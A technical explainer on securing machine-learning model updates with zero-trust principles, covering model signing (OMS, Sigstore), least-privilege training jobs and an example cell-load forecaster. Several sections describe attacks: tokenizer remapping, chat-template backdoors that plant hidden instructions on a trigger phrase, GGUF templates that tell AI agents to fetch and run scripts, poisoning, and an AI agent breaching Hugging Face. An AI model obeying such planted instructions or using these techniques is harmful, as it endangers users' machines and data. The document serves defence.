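# Zero-Trust Pipelines for Updating Machine-Learning Models in Production Systems and Networks

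## What a model update contains and what zero trust requires of it

Organisations that run a machine-learning model in a live service usually update it to train it on newer data, correct its faults or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. Each update puts new files onto machines that other systems rely on. A model update is any change to a deployed model's weights, configuration, tokenizer or prompt template, or to the code that loads it. A zero-trust update pipeline is the series of checks an update must pass after it is made and before it goes live. The pipeline never accepts an update just because it comes from a familiar source or resembles one that passed before.

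*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, distinguishes between the producer, which makes the model, the distributor, which stores it and passes it on, and the consumer, which runs it. One organisation can hold several roles. For example, a company that downloads a model and trains it further is the consumer of the first version and the producer of the second.

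Suppose a mobile operator uses a model to forecast the load on each of 1,000 cells, the areas that each transmitter covers, and decides from the forecasts where it can put spare equipment into sleep mode at night. A supplier retrains the model every week on recent traffic, a repository stores the result, and the operator installs it. The operator therefore has to decide each week whether to let new files affect how its network runs.

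### What an update can change

The weights are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them. Anyone who can change them can in principle make the model do anything.

The configuration holds the settings that the weights depend on. In the cell forecaster, it would include the constants that convert raw traffic counts to the scale used in training. Halving one of those constants would make the forecasts wrong even if the weights were unchanged. Configuration files can also be used to run unauthorised code, according to *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (2025), which reports thousands of suspicious repositories and configuration files on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. That count comes from a scanner that relies on a language model, and a suspicious file is not necessarily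 malicious.

A language model's tokenizer turns text into whole numbers, the model predicts further numbers, and the tokenizer turns these back into text. In *Tokenizer Tampering*, Divyanshu (2026) changed single entries in that mapping for the model Phi-4. The number 3973 normally stands for "ls", which lists the contents of a folder. After the edit it stood for "rm .env", which deletes a file where developers often keep passwords. A user who asked the model to list a folder got the deletion instead, although the model had predicted the same number as before. The demonstration comes from HiddenLayer, a security vendor with an interest in the problem, but the attack needs only a small edit to a text file. NVIDIA describes the same weakness, noting that common tokenizer software does not enforce the rule that each string should correspond to exactly one number, and that anyone with sufficient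 access to the file can remap the text.

A prompt template is a small program that arranges a conversation into the format a language model learned in training. It runs on every request, before the model receives anything. An altered template can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, did this by adding fewer than ten lines to such templates, without changing the models' weights. If the user's latest message contained a chosen phrase, the template put a hidden instruction at the start of the prompt, above the deployer's instructions. Otherwise the prompt was unchanged. Across eighteen models, factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average when the phrase appeared, with no measurable loss when it did not. Hugging Face's automated scans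 did not detect the backdoor.

Some models also ship with Python code that must run before the weights can be used. Researchers who devise a new kind of layer often cannot describe it in a configuration file, so they supply the program that builds it. Once the user switches on a trust setting, the loading library runs that program with the same privileges as any other program on the machine. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems* (Siddiq, Romel et al., 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories on Hugging Face, or 1.74%. The share is small, but the study's examples include DeepSeek-R1, a prominent open model. Besides distorting a model's answers, loading code can steal files or open a connection through which an attacker controls the machine.

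A forecaster that works on numbers would need no tokenizer or prompt template, but it would still have weights and configuration, and perhaps loading code. A check on the weights alone would miss a change to the rest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) examined the common practice of signing weights or packaged programs but not templates and auxiliary files, and found that this did not protect the model's behaviour. Signing the whole bundle, and verifying it when the model runs, stops the paper's attack by construction. The paper adds that public model sites rarely work this way because their users treat templates and configuration as freely editable.

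### Digests, signatures, certificates and attestations

A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing any bit gives a different one. If the operator knows the digest of the forecaster that its supplier finished on Friday, it can compute the digest of the file that arrived on Monday and compare the two. A mismatch proves that the files differ, but not why. *BadNets* (2017), an early study of backdoors in neural networks, reports a public model whose data matched neither of the digests that its page had listed over time. The paper speculates that the maintainer had simply updated the model and forgotten to update the digest.

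Someone who can replace a file can often replace the digest published beside it. A public-key signature addresses this problem. The signer has two linked keys, publishes one, and uses the other, which is kept secret, to compute a signature over the digest. Anyone with the public key can then verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly that digest. Forging the signature without the private key is infeasible.

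The consumer also needs to know who owns a public key, which the key itself does not show. A certificate is a statement that a given key belongs to a given name, signed by an authority the consumer already trusts. That authority may hold a certificate from a higher authority, and so on up a chain.

An attestation is a signed statement by a named identity about a model or a step in making it. CoSAI sorts the claims by content. An integrity claim ties the model to a digest ("this week's forecaster has digest X"). A provenance claim describes how the producer made it ("we trained it with this program on the traffic records of these four weeks"). A property claim covers anything else, such as the forecaster's average error on a test set. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore, a framework for signing software, packages such a statement in a signed envelope, inside a bundle that also contains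 the certificate chain or public key the recipient needs to check it.

CoSAI recommends that consumers first decide whether they trust the identity behind a claim, and only then check the signature. If they trust the identity and the signature is valid, they accept the contents. The contents may still be false, but the signature identifies who made the claim, so consumers know whose later claims to discount.

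Signing removes the risk of a distributor altering the model only if the signature covers every file and the consumer verifies it, so CoSAI's conclusion that signing removes this risk completely is too strong. Even when both conditions hold, a distributor can serve an old version whose signature is still valid.

### Zero trust

Zero trust grew out of a problem in office networks. Organisations put a firewall around the internal network and trusted whatever was inside it, so an intruder who got past the firewall could move about freely. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the reference text from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines zero trust as a collection of ideas for deciding each access request accurately, and granting only the privileges the task needs, on a network the defender treats as already compromised.

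Model distribution has a similar problem, except that people trust a model's reputation instead of a firewall. In 2026 a Hugging Face repository imitated a newly released OpenAI model, copying its description almost word for word, and included a loading script that installed data-stealing software on Windows machines. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the repository topped the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours. The attackers had probably inflated the download count to make the repository look trustworthy.

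The genuine site can also be compromised. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the company's production infrastructure in July and gained access to internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, but Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the intruder stole cloud and other internal credentials. A consumer who accepts whatever the site serves must rely on the site's own investigation to know whether the models were altered.

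Rose and colleagues set out seven tenets, which they describe as an ideal that an organisation may only partly reach. The tenets concern people, programs and devices that ask for access to data or services. Applying them to models requires interpretation. An update can be treated as a request to run on the consumer's machines, which the consumer judges like any other request. *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (Katsis, Karim and Bertino, 2025) gives some support for this reading, since it lists the onboarding of outside applications and models among the gaps that zero trust exposes in open radio networks.

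| Tenet, in short | Demand on a model update |
|---|---|
| All data sources and computing services are resources to protect | Every file that can alter behaviour falls under the checks, as do the training machines and the model store |
| Network location does not confer trust | An update from the internal store faces the same checks as one from a public site |
| Access is per session, with least privilege | Last week's approval does not carry over, and the running model gets only the files and connections it needs |
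| Policy is dynamic | The consumer's admission policy lists the signers, formats, provenance and test results it accepts, and can change the day a key leaks |
| The organisation monitors the integrity of its assets | The machine that will run the model reports what software it is running, in a form another machine can verify |
| Authentication and authorisation come before access | The checks finish before any file loads, and run again at each reload |
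| The organisation collects data and learns from it | The consumer logs acceptances, refusals and live behaviour, and revises its policy accordingly |

Rose and colleagues use two components to apply the tenets. A policy decision point decides whether to grant a request, and a policy enforcement point carries out the decision. Inside the decision point, a policy engine evaluates the request against the rules and logs the result, while a policy administrator sends the matching command to the enforcement point. For the cell forecaster, the decision point could be a service that approves or rejects an update based on the admission policy and the update's signatures. The enforcement point would be the loader on the forecasting server, which opens the files only after approval.

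Rose and colleagues advise placing the enforcement point close to the resource, so that the area past it, which they call an implicit trust zone, is as small as possible. They compare the enforcement point to the security checkpoint at an airport. Passengers and staff past the checkpoint share one area and are all trusted equally, because the checkpoint can apply no further rules to them there.

An attacker can exploit even a short gap between checking a model and loading it. Hugging Face's diffusers library read a repository's configuration in one network request to check for unreviewed code, then loaded the model in another. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports that Zafran Security could change the configuration between the two requests, a window of about 0.3 seconds, and run code the check had not covered. Hugging Face fixed this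 by moving the check to the step that loads the code.

### How models differ from ordinary software

Software publishers have signed their updates for years, and much of that practice applies to model updates. One complication is size, since a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes. Computing its digests takes noticeable time, and its many files have to stay together as a set. CoSAI warns that the set can become inconsistent if each file is signed separately, and it recommends signing a single manifest that lists the files and their digests.

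Models also change hands and form more often than most programs do. Fogel and colleagues note that the large producers typically release full-precision weights, while volunteers make the compressed versions that many people run. Compression changes the files, so the original producer's digest no longer matches, and a consumer cannot tell from the mismatch whether the volunteer made any other changes. In CoSAI's scheme, whoever transforms a model signs the new version each time. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that further training may alter only some of the weights, and argues for measuring and re-signing those parts without verifying the whole model again.

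The most important difference is that nobody can tell what a model is intended to do by reading its weights. A reviewer can search a program's source code for a line that sends passwords abroad, but a model's weights contain no such line. *BadNets* predicted that backdoors would be difficult to detect because the behaviour of a trained network is inherently hard to explain. CoSAI observes that failures are also hard to recognise in operation, because they tend to be subtle and may show only over many interactions. The consumer therefore needs signed records of how the producer made the model, and tests of what it does, to learn what inspection cannot reveal.

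### Tampered and poisoned updates

A tampered update is one that somebody altered after its producer finished it. Suppose an intruder in the repository changes a scaling constant in the forecaster's configuration. The file's digest no longer matches the one the supplier signed, and the operator's check fails. The intruder could sign the altered set with their own key, and that signature would be mathematically valid, so the operator must check who signed as well as whether the signature verifies. Fogel and colleagues' template attack is an example of tampering, since the attacker edits a finished model and republishes it.

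An update is poisoned when someone manipulates its training so that the finished model misbehaves, even though its files are unaltered. Suppose the intruder instead changes the supplier's traffic records, lowering the figures for forty cells on evenings with a football match. The supplier unknowingly trains on the false records and signs the resulting model. Every digest matches and the signature is genuine, but the model leads the operator to switch off equipment that the crowd needs on match evenings. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification* states more generally that checks on the model alone may not detect poisoned data, because producers lack an efficient way to bind records of the training data to the resulting model.

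Integrity checks therefore detect tampering, with near certainty when they cover every file, but they do not detect poisoning. To detect poisoning, the operator can use provenance records, which can reveal an unexpected data source, and behavioural tests, which can find a fault only if they happen to trigger it. Both give far less assurance than a digest gives against tampering, so an attacker who can reach the training data has good reason to poison it rather than tamper with the model files.

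### The order of the steps

The supplier and operator first limit who can change the forecasting model, its training data and the machines that build it. The supplier signs the complete set of files as soon as training ends because, as CoSAI points out, an insider could otherwise alter the model before publication. The supplier also records, in signed attestations, which data, code and earlier model went into the new one. The repository then distributes the update with evidence that it is the current version.

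When an update arrives, the operator's loader checks its signatures, formats and records against the admission policy, first on an isolated test machine and later again on the live server. These checks come before the tests for poisoning because testing a model means running it, which may execute code that came with it. An update that passes the tests goes to a few of the 1,000 cells, then to more while the operator compares forecast load with measured load. If the two diverge, the operator withdraws the update and returns to an earlier version that its policy still allows.

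## Finding who can change the model and cutting their access

Many people and programs handle the cell forecaster or its data, from the counters that measure traffic in each cell to the server that runs the forecasts. The supplier and the operator each need a full list of those that could alter the forecaster, because a forgotten account keeps its access.

### Listing everyone with access

The easiest way to find who can change the model is to start at the forecasting server and work backwards. The server loads the model from a folder that perhaps a deployment job and four administrators can write to. The deployment job copies its files from the model repository, so the next step is to find out who can write there, and so on back to the traffic counters. The list should include scheduled jobs and supporting services as well as people. Backup software, for example, can overwrite a model when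 it restores an old copy.

Indirect access is easy to miss. The repository's settings might allow uploads only from the weekly training job's account. But if twelve engineers can edit the script that the job runs, any of them can upload a file by adding a line to the script. So can two administrators who can add people to that group of engineers. In total, fifteen people and programs can change what is in the repository. To find them all, the supplier starts a list with the account in the settings, adds any person or program that can edit, impersonate or reset the password of something already on the list, and repeats this until no new names turn up.

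Logs show which of its permissions each account uses. In *A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications*, a NIST guide for applications built from many small services, Chandramouli and Butcher (2023) note that organisations often do not know every legitimate request in their own systems. They recommend recording the requests that services currently make, then writing rules that allow only those, a method they call "observe and lock down". For the forecaster, the recording has to last more than a week or it may miss the retraining job, and someone has to manually add rare events such as restoring a backup. An intruder already inside would look like ordinary traffic in the recording, so a person should ask what each request is for before allowing it. A permission that an account never uses in the logs is an obvious one to remove.

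For the cell forecaster, the finished list might look like this:

| Point of change | Who holds access | What an attacker there could do | Which later check would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic records | The operator's collection service; data engineers at both companies | Lower the figures for chosen cells, which poisons the next model | Provenance records, if the collection service signed the original data; tests for poisoning, if they cover those cells |
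| Training code and settings | The supplier's developers; administrators of the code store | Train a backdoor into the model | Provenance records that name the code version, if someone reviews that version; tests for poisoning |
| Training job and its machines | The job's own account; machine administrators; anyone who can edit the job | Swap the finished model before the supplier signs it | Provenance records, if the attacker does not control the system that writes them; tests for poisoning |
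| Signing service | The release job; the service's administrators | Obtain a valid signature on a tampered update | A transparency log (a public record of signing events that nobody can quietly edit), if the supplier compares it with its own releases |
| Model repository | The upload job; repository administrators; the hosting company | Alter a file, or serve an old version | The signature check for an altered file; a check that the version is current for an old one |
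| Admission policy | The operator's security team; anyone who can edit the policy file | Add their own key to the list of accepted signers | No check that relies on the policy; a review of changes to the policy itself |
| Test machine | The operator's test engineers | Record a pass for a model that failed | Staged release, if forecast and measured load diverge |
| Forecasting server | The deployment job; server administrators | Change the files after the checks, or replace the loader | Remote attestation (a hardware-signed report of what software the machine is running); a fresh check at each reload |

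Cutting access matters most for the data, the code and the training job, because signature checks cannot catch changes made before the supplier signs. The admission policy also needs special care, since an attacker who can edit it can make the signature check accept their own key. The policy is a text file and not part of the model, so it is easy to leave off the list.

### A separate identity for each job

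If data collection, training and deployment share one account, the logs cannot show which job made a change. The account must also have every permission any of the jobs needs, so a flaw in the collection program could let an attacker deploy a model.

Chandramouli and Butcher recommend giving each service its own identity. Network addresses cannot serve as identities because services move between machines, and proxies and load balancers hide the caller's address from the receiving service. Their example of a suitable identity is a SPIFFE ID, a string that identifies one service under the open standard SPIFFE. The training job's ID might end in "/training/cell-forecast". A service usually carries its ID in a certificate that other services can verify. Both sides present certificates when they connect, so the repository can verify which job is uploading, and the job can verify that it has reached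 the real repository.

The system that issues the certificates must first recognise the job, for example by its machine and program. Anyone who can start a matching program on that machine can obtain the job's identity, so they belong on the list too.

Certificates should also expire quickly. Chandramouli and Butcher would ideally have services prove their identity on every request, but they think this would slow responses too much. They settle for checking identity when a connection opens and limiting how long the connection can stay open, usually to the lifetime of the certificate or to as little as 15 to 30 minutes. If certificates last an hour and connections half an hour, a thief who copies a new certificate and its private key can open a final connection just before the certificate expires, for a total of slightly less than 90 minutes of access. A stolen permanent password works until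 somebody changes it. Short lifetimes are much less useful against an intruder who remains on the training machine, because the machine keeps receiving new certificates.

### Reducing what a training job can do

Under least privilege, each job starts with no permissions. If it needs access, it gets read permission by default, and someone has to give a reason before it can write. The forecasting program needs to read the model but never to change it, so its account should have no write access to the model folder. An attacker who takes over the program then cannot use that account to leave an altered model for the next restart. Read access should also be limited, since the traffic records could reveal where people gather.

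Identity-based rules can be very narrow. In an example from Chandramouli and Butcher, one named service may call another only on a single port and a single path, and only with GET, the web command for fetching data. The supplier could write a similar rule that lets the training job fetch only this month's traffic records from the data store.

Imagine that the weekly training job began as an engineer's experiment and still runs under the whole team's account. The supplier could reduce its permissions as follows:

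| What the job uses | Permissions before | Permissions after |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic records | Read and change the records of every customer | Read the four weeks of records that this run needs |
| Training code | Read and change all code | Read one reviewed version |
| Model repository | Write to every folder, including the one the operator installs from | Add new files to a folder for candidate models, without overwriting or deleting any |
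| Signing key | Holds a copy | No access; a separate release job requests the signature |
| Test results | Read and change | No access |
| Internet | Connect to any address | No access; software libraries come from an internal store |
| Credential | Permanent password in a settings file | One-hour certificate, renewed while the job runs |

If an attacker slipped malicious code into a software library that the job uses, the old permissions would let that code replace the model the operator installs and sign the replacement with the supplier's key. The code could also falsify the stored traffic records, so later models would be wrong even after the supplier removed the library.

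Under the new permissions, the code can still ruin the model the job is training, because a training job has to be able to write a model. But the code cannot sign the model, change the test results or alter the records that next week's run will use. To reach the operator's network, the bad model would have to get past a release job and tests that the attacker does not control.

The supplier may remove a permission that the training job needs. Chandramouli and Butcher describe changing a rule, observing the effect on the running system and adjusting the rule. The supplier can do this with a trial run of the training job, which is safer than discovering a missing permission just before a release.

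The rules have to hold even when the job's own code is malicious. Chandramouli and Butcher therefore place the enforcement in a sidecar proxy, a separate program that runs beside each service and intercepts all its network traffic. They require the enforcement to be impossible for traffic to bypass, verifiable by others, and independent of the application's code. This suits services that call one another over a network. But a training job may read its data from a shared disk, and its requests might never pass through the proxy, so the supplier has to set the same limits in the disk's permissions.

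### Dividing the network

Network segmentation splits a network into parts and restricts the traffic between them. It is older than identity rules, but zero trust does not make it redundant. Chandramouli and Butcher argue that organisations cannot yet rely on identity rules alone, partly because some regulations and industry standards still require network controls. But detailed network rules are hard to maintain because someone has to update them whenever a service moves, so Chandramouli and Butcher suggest keeping the network rules fairly stable and putting the detail into the identity rules.

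The supplier might let its training machines connect only to the data store, the code store and the candidate folder. If someone then mistakenly gives the training job permission to deploy models, the job still cannot reach the machines that handle releases. Likewise, if an administrator overlooks an open network route, the identity rules can refuse requests that arrive through it.

Outgoing traffic needs the same attention, because malicious code often has to contact the attacker to fetch instructions or deliver stolen data. Chandramouli and Butcher describe an egress gateway, which controls which services may connect to outside systems. The gateway can also hold the credentials for those systems, so the services behind it never handle them. In the cell example, it could hold the certificate for uploading to the operator's repository, so an intruder on a training machine would find no copy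 to steal. Jeremy Powell, the security chief of the log-management company Sumo Logic, told Infosecurity Magazine that the defences that matter now are "the unglamorous ones", and named egress control, segmentation, careful handling of credentials and fast detection.

### Separating training from approval

If the party that trains a model also approves it, an attacker needs to compromise only that party. In the cell example, the supplier trains and the operator approves, so the two roles already belong to different companies. This separation adds little protection, though, if the operator approves each update by reading a test score from the supplier's training job.

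The operator should run its own tests on data that neither the supplier nor the training job can change. Otherwise an attacker who lowers the recorded traffic on match evenings in the training data could do the same to the test data, and the poisoned model would score well for predicting the false figures. The operator's counters produce the original records, so the operator can set some aside for testing before sending the rest to the supplier.

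An operator that retrains its own models has to create the same separation between two teams. Separate accounts are not enough if one administrator controls both, because that administrator, or someone who steals their credentials, could train a model and then approve it.

Some changes need two-person approval, which means they take effect only after a second person has agreed to them. It matters most for changes that later checks are unlikely to catch, such as edits to the admission policy, new permissions and changes to what the training job runs. The approval should apply to the digest of the exact file that the second person read. Otherwise, the person who wrote a new policy can get a harmless version approved and add another signer afterwards.

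The two approvers also need logins that an attacker cannot easily steal. Chandramouli and Butcher call for multi-factor authentication that resists phishing, so that a fake login page cannot collect what an attacker needs to log in. They also want organisations to check that every change to their directories matches a valid request. This check could catch an attacker who adds an account to the group of approvers.

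Requiring two people to approve every weekly model update would probably add little safety. An operator with twenty models would need 1,040 approvals a year, and the reviewers could not tell from the weights whether anything was wrong, so they would soon approve out of habit. It makes more sense for two people to approve the rules and any exceptions, and for automated checks to decide on routine updates. In an emergency, one engineer on night duty should be able to withdraw a faulty model and return to a version that the policy still allows, but installing a model that has not passed the checks should require two people.

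### Access that the operator cannot cut

All these measures apply to accounts that the supplier or the operator controls. But if either downloads a model from a public site, to use directly or train further, the publisher and the site can both change what arrives. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is a reason not to trust the site even when the publisher is reputable. In two other incidents that year, the publishers were the attackers.

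The first was the repository that impersonated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal information in text. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the company identified the repository on 7 May and that Hugging Face later removed it. Part of HiddenLayer's evidence that the 244,000 downloads were inflated is that 657 of the 667 accounts that had "liked" the repository had names that followed one of two patterns typical of automatically generated accounts. Neither count reliably shows how many people ran the model.

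The attackers added only one instruction to the copied description, which was to run a script that fetched its commands from a public text-sharing site. They could therefore change what the script did without changing any file in the repository, and comparing digests would not have revealed the change. Checking the publisher would have worked better, since the genuine model came from OpenAI's own account. A machine without internet access could not have fetched the commands.

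In the second incident, the publisher uploaded the models and later made them harmful. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November and finding five malicious models. All five used GGUF, a format that stores a model's weights and prompt template in one file. Two came from the account Mir2k, and each contained a Windows program hidden in a part of the file that model-running software ignores. That same day, the account changed the prompt templates so that the models began every answer with a command for the user to run. Running it would start the hidden program, which could steal passwords and record keystrokes.

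The upload dates are uncertain. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives 22 and 24 November, while HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* gives 14 and 16 November. The template was therefore harmless for between two and twelve days, and anyone who checked only its text during that time would have found nothing wrong.

The other three models came from an account called timdedid and contained no hidden program. Their templates targeted AI agents that can run commands on the user's machine. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that when a message contained "What is", the template instructed the agent to download and run a script. Such an agent might do so without further action from the user, so its permissions matter as much as the training job's.

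The number of infected machines is unknown. The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, including 1,946 for the two Mir2k models. The title of Düzgün's report refers to victims, but Düzgün points out in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Mir2k copies from before 26 November also lacked the template that told users to run the command.

Accounts also differ on when Hugging Face took the models down. Düzgün wrote that they were still online on 27 November. On 28 November, Faisal reported that Hugging Face had already disabled them, although a copy of one remained on Ollama, another service for sharing models. In *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, an article on the Hong Kong news site HK01, 黃 writes that the models were fully removed on 29 November and had been downloaded 2,807 times by then.

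Consumers should not assume that the site will find such templates. Pillar Security (2025), a vendor that had demonstrated malicious templates in GGUF files more than a year earlier, reported them to Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally. By its account, the responses indicated that the platforms did not consider the problem their own flaw and left users to vet models. It also found that an attacker could make the repository's web page show a clean template while the downloaded file contained a malicious one. A reviewer therefore has to inspect the file itself.

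A consumer who had recorded the digest of a Mir2k file before 26 November would have noticed the change to the template, because the template is part of the file. But the recorded file already contained the hidden program. Finding that program requires checking the file's structure, which can reveal data after the end of the weights. Düzgün published a tool that does this without running the model. Signatures would have helped only a consumer whose admission policy named the producers it trusted, since Mir2k could have signed both versions.

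## Signing the model's files

Each weekly training run gives the supplier a folder of files for the forecaster, and the operator needs a way to check all of them. The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format lets the operator do this with a single signature for the whole folder. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body for open-source software security, published the format in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it as suitable for models of any size and file format. The Sigstore project's free model-signing program creates and checks the signatures.

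### Building the signature

The program first computes a digest of each file in the folder, except those that the version-control system Git keeps there and any others the signer excludes. For a very large file, it can instead compute a digest of each piece, so that several processor cores can work on the file at once. Each piece is 1 GB by default, according to Sigstore's *Releases*, the program's change notes.

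The program then lists the path and digest of each file in a manifest. CoSAI recommends converting the manifest to a canonical form, one fixed way of writing it. Otherwise, two programs could list the same files in different orders and produce different bytes for the same model. A canonical manifest can also provide a root digest, a single fingerprint for the whole model. If d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the digests of three files in a fixed order, the root digest could be H(d₁ ‖ d₂ ‖ d₃), where H is the hash function that computes digests and ‖ joins values end to end. Other documents, such as a record of how the supplier trained the model, can then refer to the model by this value.

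Next, the program writes the manifest as an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about software. It puts the statement in a Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE), together with the signature and a label that the recipient's software uses to interpret the contents. CoSAI considered richer formats for the manifest, such as SPDX, which companies use to list the components of their software, but found that they do more than signing requires.

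Finally, the program attaches the verification material, which the recipient needs to check the signature. Depending on how the supplier signs, this is a public key, a chain of certificates, or a certificate with an entry from a transparency log. The result is one file, named model.sig by default, which the supplier stores beside the model.

A signed manifest specifies which files belong together. If the supplier signed each file separately, an intruder in the repository could combine this week's weights with last month's configuration, and both signatures would verify. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes this as a drawback of per-file signing.

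The supplier could also pack the whole model into one archive and sign that. Red Hat objects that changing a single setting would then require signing and redistributing the entire archive. With a manifest, the supplier computes one new digest, signs the new manifest, and sends only the changed file and the new signature. Consumers can also check only the files they use, which CoSAI considers important when a repository offers the same model in several formats. Common hash functions read data block by block, so verifying an archive does not require loading all of it into memory, although Red Hat says it does.

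OMS keeps the signature separate from the model mainly for practical reasons. A signature inside the model would need its own place in every model format, and CoSAI points out that the number of formats keeps growing. It would also change the file it protects, so a verifier would have to remove it before computing the digest. A separate signature leaves the model's files unchanged, so existing software can still load them. But an intruder who cannot forge a signature can delete model.sig, so the operator's admission policy must refuse unsigned models as well as models with invalid signatures.

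### Checking the signature

The operator has to tell the program which signer to expect. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the program's documentation, explains that signing has default settings but verification does not, because no default would be sensible.

The program first checks that the signature on the statement is valid and comes from the expected signer. If not, it can stop without reading any weights. Otherwise it extracts the manifest, looks up how the signer computed the digests, and recomputes them from the files on disk. It then compares the two lists of files and digests, and finally the root digests, according to the tutorial *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool*. The model passes only if everything matches.

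Suppose the forecaster has three files: the weights, a configuration file and a loading script. The supplier signs them on Friday. Over the weekend, an intruder in the repository opens config.json and changes the scaling constant from 1000 to 500. On Monday the operator's program finds the following, with invented and shortened digests:

| Item | In the signed manifest | Computed on Monday | Result |
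|---|---|---|---|
| weights.safetensors | 4be1… | 4be1… | Match |
| config.json | 92c7… | d05a… | Mismatch |
| load.py | 17f3… | 17f3… | Match |
| Root digest | a86e… | 3c19… | Mismatch |

The signature is still valid, because the intruder did not touch model.sig. The comparison for config.json fails, and so does the one for the root digest. The intruder could make them match by writing the new digests into the manifest, but that would invalidate the supplier's signature. Signing the new manifest with another key would produce a valid signature, but from a signer the operator does not accept.

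Red Hat ran a similar test on one of IBM's Granite models. It signed the model, verified it successfully, then deleted config.json and ran the verification again. The program reported "Signature mismatch", which was a little misleading because only the files had changed. Version 1.1.0 added details of the cause to this message.

The same version added an option that weakens the check. Verification normally fails if the folder contains a file that is not in the manifest, but with this option the program ignores such files. This is convenient for someone who keeps notes in the model folder, but an intruder could add a script that the loading software runs, and verification would still pass. Version 1.1.0 also records which files the signer excluded and can skip them automatically during verification. The operator should read that list, because the signature does not protect those files.

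The verification program can also be faulty. According to Sigstore's change notes, the command-line program in version 1.0 could print that verification had passed, and return a success code, when verification had failed. An automated pipeline that relied on that code would have accepted a tampered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the error. An operator can catch this kind of fault by regularly giving its own pipeline a model with one altered file and checking that the pipeline rejects it.

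### How long hashing takes

The forecaster is small, but a language model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each fills 140 GB. A processor core that hashes 1 GB per second needs 140 seconds for that. Sixteen such cores, each hashing 1 GB pieces, finish in nine seconds if the storage can deliver 16 GB per second. If it delivers only 5 GB per second, reading the files takes 28 seconds, and using more than five cores saves no time.

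The measurements in *Sentry* suggest a slower rate. The largest model in the paper, GPT2-XL, takes up 8.6 GB and needed up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. At that rate, about 0.33 GB per second, 140 GB would take seven minutes on one core and about 27 seconds on sixteen. A seven-minute delay hardly matters for a weekly update, but it matters more for a service that starts extra copies of a model to meet demand, since each copy should pass the check before it runs.

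*Sentry* speeds up the check by hashing the weights on the graphics processor (GPU) that will run the model. It uses a Merkle tree, which splits the data into blocks, computes a digest of each block separately, and hashes the digests in pairs until one remains. GPT2-XL has about a million blocks of 8,192 bytes, so thousands of GPU threads can work at once. The fastest of the paper's three designs reads the weights in place in GPU memory and needs 54 MB of extra space for this model. A simpler design that first copies the weights into one contiguous region needs an extra 8.6 GB.

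The paper's main tests ran on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of memory. The baseline used hashlib, Python's standard hashing library, on a 64-core AMD Threadripper PRO 5995WX, and processed each model as one sequence. The fastest GPU design was between 11 and 269 times as fast as this baseline, with the largest gain for GPT2-XL with the hash function SHA3. With SHA-256, which modern processors have special instructions for, the GPU was at most 30 times as fast.

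These gains are partly due to the baseline, which probably left most of the 64 cores idle. If the work divided perfectly among them, SHA-256 would run 64 times as fast without a GPU, although memory speed would probably prevent this. The results also may not carry over to a 140 GB model, which would need at least three such GPUs just to hold its weights.

*Sentry* checks the weights after they are loaded into GPU memory, so it can catch changes made after a check on disk. But it covers only what is in GPU memory, and a consumer still has to check the configuration, tokenizer and prompt template separately.

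### Choosing how to sign

OMS works with several kinds of keys and certificates. The simplest is a long-lived key pair, which the supplier can create in seconds with free software. The operator must then get the public key through a channel that an intruder cannot alter, such as a meeting or a signed contract. A thief who copies the private key can sign models as the supplier for as long as any consumer accepts the key, and nothing reveals the forgeries. Since version 1.1.0, the supplier can keep the key in a hardware device that signs on request. An intruder on the release machine could still request signatures from the device but could not extract the key.

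A company can also run its own certificate authority, which issues certificates to its release jobs. The operator stores the authority's root certificate once and uses it to check the jobs' certificates. If a thief steals one job's key, the authority can revoke that job's certificate and issue another without the operator having to replace the root, but the operator has to learn of the revocation. A thief who steals the authority's own key can issue certificates in any name, so companies usually keep that key on a separate, well-protected machine.

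Sigstore avoids long-lived signing keys. The supplier's release job proves its identity to Sigstore through an outside provider, such as GitHub or Google, and creates a new key pair. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate that links the public key to that identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the certificate as valid just long enough to sign one model. The job signs the manifest and records the signature and certificate in Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. After that, it no longer needs the private key.

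The log is a Merkle tree, so the job can get a short proof that the log contains the new entry. The proof is the set of neighbouring digests needed to recompute the root, about 30 for a log with a billion entries. The job puts the proof and the entry's time into the bundle. The operator can verify the signature years later because the bundle shows that the job signed while the certificate was valid.

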